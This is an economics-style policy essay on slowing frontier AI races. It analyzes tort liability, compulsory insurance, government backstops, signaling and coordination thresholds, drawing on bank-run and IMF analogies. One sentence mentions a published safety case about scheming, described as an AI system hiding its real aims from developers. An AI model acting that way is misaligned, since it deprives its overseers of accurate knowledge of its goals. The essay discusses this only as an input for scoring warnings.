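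Weil's first proposed change is strict liability. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law already applies strict liability to such activities because they are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. Applying it to frontier AI would stop developers from defending themselves by pointing to what everyone else was doing.

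Strict liability alone does not help if nobody can collect after the worst disasters. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that those disasters account for most of the expected harm. He would have courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents, when the developer can still pay. The damages would reflect how much worse the accident could have been.

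Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes a possible example. OpenAI's agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without permission, and the same safeguard failure might have allowed much larger losses. Ordinary compensation covers only the money the user lost.

In the running example, suppose the danger is 8 and racing has a 20 percent chance of causing a near miss that does 1 of harm. Compensation alone costs a racing developer 0.2 on average. To raise that average to 4, half the danger, a court has to award 20 after each near miss, with 1 in compensation and 19 in punitive damages.

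Awards that large face two practical limits:

- **The Constitution.** The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. At nine times, the award is 10 and the average charge is 2, equivalent to λ = 0.25 and a threshold of 6.67.
- **Assets.** A developer that can pay only 5 expects to lose 1 on average, so the threshold is 8.

Developers could also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. If a developer halved its chance of a near miss while the danger stayed at 8, its expected charge would fall by half and it would have less reason to slow down. In the comments on his summary, Weil acknowledges this risk but answers that the punitive part should depend heavily on how closely each kind of accident is linked to catastrophic risk, so that preventing it would usually reduce that risk too. Courts would find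 this link hard to judge because experts disagree about which failures are early versions of a catastrophe. The method also gives no protection if the first serious failure is the catastrophe itself.

*Where We Are Headed, Part II*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, objects to broad tort liability for AI developers. It compares a developer to someone who finds a spring whose water makes people intelligent, and asks whether he should be liable for everything they do afterward. It also describes a startup that builds a sales agent on a developer's model and sells it to a third company, which makes responsibility harder to assign.

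That objection is strongest for ordinary misuse by customers. It is weaker against charging developers for catastrophes that their pace makes more likely, because they control that pace.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) writes that other critics (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung) accept liability but think it should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them.

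The game suggests a reason for caution about Weil's position too, because even a developer that pays for all the harm it causes has to guess what its rival will do. With λ = 0.5, two developers at a danger of 4 would both prefer a joint slowdown, but they race because the danger is below the threshold of 5. Removing that coordination problem would require heavier liability, or a pledge as well.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

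Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, and to buy more as their models gain potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). A company can't pay damages beyond its assets, but compulsory insurance can get around that limit because the company pays for the risk in advance.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person's expected payment is $1,000. A fair premium for $500,000 of cover would cost $5,000, half the expected harm of $10,000.

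But the premium has to depend on what the developer does. If the insurer can see which developers are racing and charges them alone a premium of half the danger, the threshold is 5. If it can't tell and charges everyone the same premium, racing costs nothing extra and the threshold is 10. That is worse than no insurance with a W of 1, where the threshold is 8. Similarly, if Shavell's utility is worth $200 million and has to buy $1 billion of cover, it may skip safety inspections that its insurer cannot check.

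An insurer can also influence a developer that doubts the danger. Suppose the insurer puts the danger at 10 and charges 5 for racing. A developer that puts the danger at 1 will now slow if it thinks there is any chance its rival will too. This works only if insurers estimate the danger well, and they won't charge for disasters that would leave nobody able to make a claim.

Shavell's other option is to admit only companies with enough assets. This would not weaken the incentive to take care, but it would shut out small companies that might do more good than harm. For frontier AI, it would also partly protect the richest developers from new competitors.

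Nuclear power shows what happens when private insurance isn't large enough. In 1957, US insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and utilities were unwilling to build reactors if an accident could bankrupt them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and limited total liability to the combined amount. After later changes, the system has three layers:

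1. The operator of each large reactor site buys about $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more than that, operators across the country pay up to about $158 million for each of their reactors. This brings the total to about $16 billion.
3. The industry owes nothing beyond that total, and Congress decides what further compensation to provide.

For the most serious accidents, operators also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

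A similar system for AI would make more money available to victims. But unlike a backstop for developers that slow alone, it would make racing cheaper, which could undo the incentive to slow. If the government covered everything above 1, the threshold would be 8, even for a developer rich enough to pay the full charge. If it covered everything for free, the threshold would be 10.

Under the second layer, every developer would pay into the pool after a disaster, so one that slowed would help pay for damage caused by a rival that raced, as in the 6.67 row of the table. But sharing the bill also gives companies a reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects their plants. Developers in a shared pool might accept inspections for similar reasons.

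A government could avoid much of the damage by covering only developers that slow down. If courts would otherwise hold a developer liable for its rival's disaster, this cover would lower the threshold from 6.67 back to 5.

### The law in late 2026

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the Trump administration prefers liability lawsuits to new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that current US law covers AI agents that act on their own. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects disputes over who pays.

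Members of Congress have written several proposals to settle this, none of which had become law by early December 2026:

- **The AI LEAD Act.** Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) describes a bill to treat AI systems as products. Bexis (2025) lists four grounds for suing, which are negligent design, failure to warn, broken warranties and strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects. A company that only deploys a system can ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).
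- **The Hawley–Murphy bill.** It would make operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports. Criminal penalties could still deter executives whose company has too few assets to pay.
- **The CLAIM Act.** This draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

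These proposals deal mainly with harm from products and agents in use. They might make a developer test an agent more carefully, but the developer would face little liability for training the next model quickly. A duty of care aimed at catastrophic risk is closer to the λ in the formula. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting such a duty in September, along with a power to block the release of unsafe models.

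The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Ordinary tort law is mostly state law, so a broad override could remove some liability while adding a federal duty. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require published safety plans and outside audits, backed by civil penalties, according to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A separate Senate draft from March would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override certain state rules but let states offer greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

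The proposal closest to Weil's is a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), which would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2026), which published the bill, victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its model acted on its own. A California law that took effect in January 2026 already bars that defense but doesn't make developers strictly liable.

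Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and plan bills that may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

The European Union has dropped a directive on AI liability that the European Commission proposed in 2022. It would have helped victims get evidence from companies and let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A separate product liability directive, which EU member states must apply from December 9, 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI. It makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but victims still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury.

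### Adding regulation to liability

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei argued that AI regulation should add to tort liability without replacing or weakening it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this passage and agrees. Amodei would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, and divide responsibility according to fault. Under his proposal, obeying AI legislation would not protect a company from lawsuits. He also argues that liability alone is not enough, and wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas.

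Amodei's standard is negligence, which is less demanding than Weil's. If courts treated racing as normal for the industry, negligence would leave the threshold at 6.67 or higher. But the speed limits he proposes could help courts decide what reasonable care means. In many US states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence unless the company has a good excuse. A developer that broke a legal speed limit could then owe damages even if its rival had broken it too, which would bring the threshold back to 5.

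## Checking whether a partial backstop will fail

Most of the help a government could realistically offer would cover only part of what keeps developers racing. If a partial backstop leaves the threshold above the developers' signals, they race as they would without it. But a measure that fails alone may still be worth having, because it can work when combined with another that also fails alone.

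### When two weak measures work together

Now suppose there are many developers instead of two, each a small part of the industry. A slowdown achieves its purpose only if a critical mass, a share κ (kappa) of frontier development, slows. Official action substitutes for a share *b* of development slowing. For example, public money for safety research might let a slowdown succeed with fewer participants. A developer that slows gains θ if enough others slow, and loses F if too few do.

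In this formula, θ is a developer's gain from a successful slowdown minus *d* and *g*. A danger of 8 in the running example therefore gives a θ of 3.

1. The slowdown succeeds if the share of developers that slow is at least κ − b.
2. A developer exactly on the threshold regards every share, from none to all, as equally likely. It therefore puts the chance of success at 1 − κ + b.
3. It is indifferent when θ(1 − κ + b) = F(κ − b).

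The threshold is **θ\* = F(κ − b)/(1 − κ + b)**. With even odds of success, it equals F. This matches the two-developer game, where F was 5, the amount a developer lost by slowing alone.

Now let κ be 0.8 and F be 6. The table shows what happens if official action supplies 0.3 of the critical mass, if insurance cuts F to 2.5, and if a government does both. The last two columns explain the result at a signal of 3 by comparing how sure of success a developer must be with how sure it would be if 3 were the threshold.

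| Measure | Threshold θ\* | Confidence needed at 3 | Confidence it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 67% | 20% |
| b = 0.3 | 6 | 67% | 50% |
| F = 2.5 | 10 | 45% | 20% |
| Both | 2.5 | 45% | 50% |

At a signal of 3, the two measures work only in combination. Supplying part of the critical mass makes success more likely, and insurance lowers the confidence a developer needs before slowing down. A government that tried each measure separately would see no change and wrongly conclude that neither works.

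The same pattern holds with only five equal developers. A developer on the threshold thinks it equally likely that none, one, two, three or all four of the others will slow. Success requires four of the five to slow, or three with official help. The four thresholds are 9, 4, 3.75 and 1.7, so only the pair works at a signal of 3.

The threshold depends on where *b* comes from. Suppose a government supplies its 0.3 by ordering 30 percent of the industry to slow down. Those developers can no longer volunteer, so the slowdown needs 0.5 from the remaining 0.7, or 71 percent of the developers that still have a choice. The threshold rises from 6 to 15, or from 2.5 to 6.25 with insurance, so the pair now fails at 3. To get the full benefit in the table, official action has to reduce the number of developers needed, not just compel some that might have joined anyway.

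### Five checks, in order

A partial backstop can fail for at least five reasons. Two checks come first because a backstop that fails either one would not work even if its sponsor (the government or other body behind it) kept its word.

| Check | Sign that the measure will fail |
|---|---|
| Is the remaining gap small enough? | θ\* is still above developers' signals, or a small error in κ would put it there |
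| Is fear the obstacle? | A developer certain that the others would slow would still race |
| Will the sponsor deliver? | It has not set the resources aside, or it can decide later not to use them |
| Can a slowdown still work? | Everyone who might join, plus *b*, falls short of κ |
| What does the announcement reveal? | Developers learn mainly that the sponsor expects others to race |

The pair of measures narrowly passes at a signal of 3. If the true critical mass is 85 percent instead of 80, the threshold rises to 3.06 and the pair fails. Nobody knows the critical mass for AI to within five percentage points, so a designer should aim for a threshold well below the signals that developers are likely to have.

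The first units of support also look more effective than they are. With F at 6, raising *b* from 0 to 0.1 cuts the threshold from 24 to 14, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 cuts it only from 6 to 4. Yet only the second, smaller cut changes what developers with signals of 5 do, because it moves the threshold below 5. A figure such as "lowered the threshold by 40 percent" is therefore of little use without the new threshold and an estimate of where the signals are.

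**Fear or temptation.** At a danger of 4, the formula gives a θ of −1, because racing would be better even if the slowdown were certain to succeed. No amount of *b* helps, and neither does insurance against being the only one to slow down.

With many developers, the temptation to race can be a problem at any level of danger. The formula assumes that a developer that races loses the benefit of a slowdown. But if the critical mass is 80 percent, a small developer can race and still get the benefit, like the fifth developer under a quorum of four. A larger *b* makes this worse because the others need that developer less. The formula applies again only if something ties the benefit to taking part, such as a quorum that includes every developer or a penalty for racing.

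Better monitoring cannot replace such a change in payoffs. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, even very fast detection cannot sustain joint pacing when both firms prefer a joint race.

A limited disaster may not slow developers down either, though many people expect such a "warning shot" to do so. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which the loser gets almost nothing. In this model, a warning shot raises everyone's estimate of the damage but leaves the pressure to be first nearly as strong. It can even speed up the race if each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, because the greater the danger seems, the more each side wants to keep its rival from winning. The warning slows the race only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example through liability or rules for sharing the winnings.

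This conflicts with the simple formula, in which a high enough signal always leads developers to slow. More danger gives a developer a reason to slow if it expects that holding back will lead to a joint slowdown, but a reason to hurry if it expects that holding back will let a reckless rival win. After an accident, it is therefore useful to ask a developer whether it now trusts its rivals less.

Suppose developers are certain that insurance will cut F to 2.5 but think there is only an even chance that the sponsor will supply its 0.3. Their confidence at the threshold is then 35 percent, halfway between 20 and 50 percent, and θ\* is 4.6. For the combination of insurance and the sponsor's contribution to work at a signal of 3, developers must think the sponsor is at least 85 percent likely to deliver.

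Sponsors have good reasons to limit their support. According to *How can the IMF catalyse private capital flows*, the IMF is a kind of credit cooperative, which cannot put too much of its members' money at risk in one country. A government backing an AI slowdown would have the strongest reason to tell its own developers to speed up if foreign developers kept racing, which is also when the slowdown is most likely to fail. Developers would probably expect this and trust the government's promise less from the start.

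A slowdown can fail even with perfect coordination. Some developers will never slow, whatever the others do, and if they make up more than half of frontier development, everyone else together with a *b* of 0.3 supplies less than the 0.8 needed. A slowdown also fails if it would come too late for safety research to use the time.

In practice, a lack of coordination and a hopeless position are hard to tell apart because they usually occur together. Corsetti and colleagues point out that almost no country has been brought down by panic alone. Countries in trouble nearly always had weak finances and serious policy mistakes before creditors ran. For AI, the two can be separated by asking what would happen if every developer the measure can reach slowed tomorrow. If an outsider would take the lead within weeks, widening the measure's membership should come before adding money.

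### When the announcement is bad news

The first four checks cover how a backstop changes payoffs. Developers also learn something from somebody's decision to offer one.

Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006), in *Signaling in a Global Game*, study this with a central bank defending a fixed exchange rate. The bank gives up the fixed rate if the share of speculators who attack exceeds its strength, a number that only the bank knows exactly. A speculator gains 1 − r from a successful attack and loses r from a failed one. The bank can raise r, for instance through higher interest rates, but this harms the bank too.

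If r is fixed at 0.4, the model is an ordinary global game. A speculator at the threshold needs a 40 percent chance of success, so the exchange rate collapses if the bank's strength is below 0.6. The same calculation suggests that raising r to 0.5 would save every bank with strength above 0.5.

That suggestion is unreliable, because speculators see the increase and can work out which banks would make it. A very weak bank would not raise r if it would lose more by doing so than by giving up the exchange rate. A very strong one faces too small an attack to need a defense. So raising r reveals that a bank's strength is in the middle, and speculators can respond to this in more than one way.

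Suppose that raising r to 0.5 costs the bank 0.3. In one equilibrium, speculators ignore an increase, so no bank raises r, and every bank with a strength below 0.6 collapses. In another, speculators back off when a bank raises r to 0.5. Some banks with a strength of 0.3 or a little more then raise r and survive, and only those below 0.3 collapse. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap because the policymaker's best choice depends on how people expect to interpret it. They also warn that a costly defense can backfire by showing speculators that the bank is anxious.

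An AI developer could make similar inferences from a government's offer to cover its losses. The government wouldn't make the offer if it thought the danger was trivial, and wouldn't need to if it expected developers to slow anyway. Developers can therefore infer that the government takes the danger seriously, which is a reason to slow, but also that it doubts their rivals will slow without compensation, which is a reason to race.

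The first inference has no counterpart in a bank run. Depositors who hear that their bank is weak have a reason to withdraw, but news that AI is more dangerous gives developers a reason to slow down. An announcement should therefore do less harm in the AI case, if developers learn more from it about the danger than about each other.

A sponsor can also avoid most of the problem by acting early. When r is fixed in advance, speculators learn nothing from it and the ordinary calculation holds. Likewise, if a law passed before anyone had evidence of danger set out the cover for developers that slow alone, developers couldn't infer from it what the government had since learned.

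### How much developers would learn from a sponsor

The power of a signal depends on how well informed the sponsor is. In the model by Brandes and Schüle, private creditors see whether the IMF stays or leaves before deciding for themselves. The table again assumes that creditors stay if they are at least 50 percent sure of being paid, but this time the IMF adds no new money. The figures are the resources the country needs to survive, as a share of its debt.

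| What the IMF does | IMF holds half the debt | IMF holds a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Stays, knowing much less than creditors | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Leaves, knowing much less than creditors | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Stays, knowing much more than creditors | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves, knowing much more than creditors | 1 | 1 |

A badly informed IMF has influence only in proportion to its share of the debt. Whether it stays or leaves changes what the country needs by 0.5 if it holds half the debt and by 0.1 if it holds a tenth. Creditors copy a much better informed IMF, so its influence is the same however little it has lent.

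The same influence makes it dangerous for the IMF to leave. A country with resources of 0.9 survives in every row of the table except the last, where all its private creditors follow the IMF in leaving.

Something like this happened in Britain in 1866. The Bank of England inspected the books of Overend, Gurney & Co., a London finance house, found it close to bankruptcy and declined to help. According to the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (House of Commons, 2008), the company suspended payments the next day and a run began on all the banks. The Bank lent £4 million that day, but as many as ten banks suspended payments over the following three weeks. The refusal was not the only bad news, because the company really was failing.

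A government with evaluators inside every frontier developer could become the well-informed sponsor in the bottom half of the table. Even a small backstop from that government might then persuade developers to slow down. But if it later let the backstop lapse, developers might conclude that it had seen evidence of others racing, and they could be less willing to slow down than if it had never offered one. A backstop that renews automatically unless the sponsor gives public reasons for ending it would reduce this risk.

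### Warnings that rivals distrust

A developer with strong evidence of danger could also try to persuade its rivals to slow down by showing them the evidence. But developers who would like to race alone have the same reason to issue warnings, since they gain when a rival slows.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines this problem with two competing labs. Each lab has a private system for detecting dangerous developments, and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other lab.

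The model has two main results. In the first, called a hysteresis trap, labs set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. In the second, labs disclose selectively to make a warning look more severe, for instance by sharing their most alarming test results and leaving out the reassuring ones. Rivals who suspect this then trust all shared evidence less, including the honest part.

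A simple calculation, separate from that model, shows how much harm suspicion can do. Suppose a rival thinks the danger has a one in four chance of being 8 and is otherwise 1. The rival then receives a warning that the danger is 8.

| How often the rival thinks the sender would give this warning at a danger of 1 | Rival's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|
| Never | 8.0 |
| One time in ten | 6.4 |
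| Half the time | 3.8 |

In the last case, the rival's estimate is below 5, so in the two-developer game the rival would race even if it were sure the sender would slow down. The warning was true, and the sender may have been honest.

The early-warning model's remedy is that rivals should be nearly able to verify the evidence themselves. This fits the case for shared evaluators and also suggests sharing methods before results. If developers had already agreed on a set of tests and run them on their own models, the rest could check a warning from one much more easily. The paper also offers a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case about scheming, which is when an AI system hides its real aims from its developers.

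A sponsor should avoid relying on warnings from a company that stands to benefit. If a developer could trigger the backstop by reporting its own alarming results, it would have another reason to exaggerate them, and its rivals would also have another reason to disbelieve it.

### Northern Rock, 2007

Three financial cases show what these failures look like in practice. None involves AI, and in each case investors or depositors were the ones deciding whether to run.

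Northern Rock was Britain's fifth-largest bank by mortgage assets. By the summer of 2007, ordinary deposits made up only 23 percent of its funding, and it borrowed most of the rest from financial markets. Short-term lending markets froze on August 9. *Reflections on Northern Rock* (Shin 2009) describes how the bank told its regulators of its difficulties within days, and how the authorities then spent a month privately looking for a buyer.

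According to the Treasury Committee, the public learned that the bank had asked for emergency support when the BBC reported it at 8:30 p.m. on September 13. The Bank of England announced the terms at 7 a.m. the next day. Queues formed outside the bank's branches that day, and its website later crashed.

Depositors had partial insurance, which covered the first £2,000 in full and 90 percent of the next £33,000. Someone with £35,000 in the bank could therefore lose £3,300. If queuing cost that person £50 in time and lost interest, it was worthwhile once the chance of failure exceeded about 1.5 percent. Someone with £50,000 could lose £18,300, so the threshold fell to about 0.3 percent. Because queuing cost so little, even insurance that covered over 90 percent of a deposit removed very little of the reason to run.

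The bank's accounts, which Shin reproduces, show how much money left.

| Source of funding (£ billion) | June 2007 | December 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail deposits | 24.4 | 10.5 |
| Wholesale funding | 26.7 | 11.5 |
| Covered bonds | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| Securitized notes | 45.7 | 43.1 |
| Bank of England loan | 0 | 28.5 |

Retail deposits and wholesale funding (short- and medium-term money from markets) fell by a combined £29.1 billion. The Bank of England's loan replaced almost exactly that amount, rather than keeping private money in the bank as a catalytic loan would have. The queues ended only after the government promised on September 17 to guarantee the bank's deposits in full.

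The announcement probably caused the depositors' run, but Shin argues that the decisive run had happened earlier and out of public view, when professional lenders declined to renew their loans. The emergency loan was a response to that earlier run. The leak, the weak insurance and the bank's real problems all affected depositors at once, so we can't use this case to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the weak insurance.

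For AI, Northern Rock is good evidence that a backstop covering most of a loss can fail when people lose little by acting on their fear. Like a depositor, a developer that has slowed can act quickly and with little loss, in its case by racing again. The case is poor evidence that announcing support would make developers race, because the bad news was about the bank's own weakness. It also provides no evidence about the temptation to race while others slow down, because depositors gained nothing by withdrawing when others didn't.

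### A promise the European Central Bank never had to keep

In the summer of 2012, investors were selling Spanish and Italian government bonds, partly because they feared that other investors would sell. The selling raised borrowing costs, which made the debts harder to repay and gave investors more reason to sell. Spain's ten-year borrowing cost reached about 7.5 percent in late July.

On July 26 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the ECB would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the ECB published the terms of a program to buy government bonds with one to three years left to run. It set no limit in advance on how much it would buy, but a country had to accept conditions from the euro area's rescue fund before the ECB would buy its bonds.

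By the end of the year, Spain's ten-year borrowing cost was about 5.3 percent, and Italy's had fallen from about 6.6 percent in July to 4.5 percent. The ECB has never bought a bond under the program. The promise held even though Germany's constitutional court challenged the program's legality in 2014 and the European Court of Justice didn't uphold it until 2015.

This is the best-known example of a backstop that seems to have worked without costing anything, which is what insurance for developers that slow alone is meant to do. It shows that a believable promise can change behavior before anyone claims on it. But this backstop wasn't partial, since the ECB could supply the whole critical mass. In the formula, such a sponsor has a *b* equal to κ, which brings θ\* to zero. The ECB could promise that much because it creates the currency in which the bonds are repaid. No government could make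 the same kind of promise to a developer, because it can't create the lead that the developer gives up.

The case also doesn't show how the ECB would have behaved if a country had asked for help and then broken the conditions. Because nobody tested the promise, its success depended on what investors believed. Other policies were also changing that year, so we can't attribute the whole fall in borrowing costs to the program. A government that copied the ECB's confident language but put a visible cap on its support would be making developers a quite different promise.

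### IMF programs and the trouble with size

IMF programs are closer to the partial backstop in the formula, and there have been enough of them to measure an average effect. They also show that announced figures can be misleading. In *Lending less than meets the eye*, Smalhout (2001) argues that the fine print of the packages for South Korea ($58.4 billion), Brazil ($41.5 billion) and Argentina ($40 billion) provided for less lending than those figures suggested.

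Mexico's $26.5 billion program was an extreme case, since apparently only $1.5 billion of it was new money available immediately. One critic quoted in the Euromoney article thought the announcement had hurt Mexico by showing that it was more worried than it should have been. If a sponsor promised AI developers a *b* of 0.3 and supplied the same fraction of it as in Mexico's case, the true *b* would be about 0.017. Even with F cut to 2.5, the threshold would be about 9, barely below the 10 with insurance alone.

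A larger sum was not enough for Argentina, which stopped paying its foreign debts in December 2001, less than a year after officials announced its package.

Giannini and Cottarelli (2002), in *Bedfellows, Hostages, or Perfect Strangers?*, describe catalytic finance as an attempt to avoid both bailing out private investors with huge sums of public money and forcing them to stay. They conclude that it may be useful in other settings but is less reliable in capital account crises, when foreign money leaves a country quickly. This raises a serious doubt about the whole approach, because a partial backstop has to work by coordination in those crises.

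Later evidence is more favorable, with limits. Krahnke (2020), in *Doing more with less*, studied up to 103 countries between 1990 and 2018. In the raw data, countries in IMF programs attracted less foreign capital than others, but this is weak evidence that the programs deterred investors, because countries go to the IMF when they are already in trouble. To separate the programs' effect from that trouble, Krahnke used the fact that the IMF lends to countries beyond its regular borrowers in years when it has plenty of money. Krahnke estimated that programs increased private inflows on average.

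The benefit shrank as IMF loans grew. In a first estimate, it disappeared once a loan exceeded about 8 percent of a country's annual output. When Krahnke also corrected for countries in the worst trouble asking for the largest loans, it disappeared at about 5 percent. Roughly a quarter of the loans were larger than that.

Corsetti and colleagues' model predicts the opposite, that a larger fund keeps more creditors in. Krahnke's main explanation is that the IMF expects repayment before anyone else. Suppose a country owes private creditors 100 and could pay back 40 if it defaulted, so each would recover 40 percent. The IMF now lends 30, and the country uses the money to repay the first creditors to leave. If the country still defaults, the IMF takes 30 of the 40, and the creditors who stayed share 10 between debts of 70. They recover 14 percent, whereas they would have recovered 33 percent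 if the IMF had lent only 10.

Krahnke suggests two further reasons: a lender with a lot at stake finds it harder to insist on reforms, and a large early payment gives private creditors a chance to leave.

The estimate of the turning point is imprecise. In the first estimate, each extra percentage point of output lent reduced the benefit by 4.1 units, with a standard error of 2.1, so the true figure could be close to zero or twice as large. Studies of the catalytic effect also disagree. Krahnke cites some that find no effect or a negative one, and one that finds foreign capital did not increase but a country's own residents became more willing to keep their savings at home.

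The 5 percent figure has no counterpart in AI, and private inflows are only a rough measure of whether creditors coordinated. But the warning that a larger *b* may also raise F can still apply to AI. A government might, for example, support a slowdown on condition that it can take over a developer's chips or models if the slowdown fails. The developer would then lose more by slowing in vain. If a *b* of 0.3 came with terms that doubled F from 6 to 12, the threshold would be 12 instead of 6. Half as much support without those terms would do slightly better, with a threshold of about 11.
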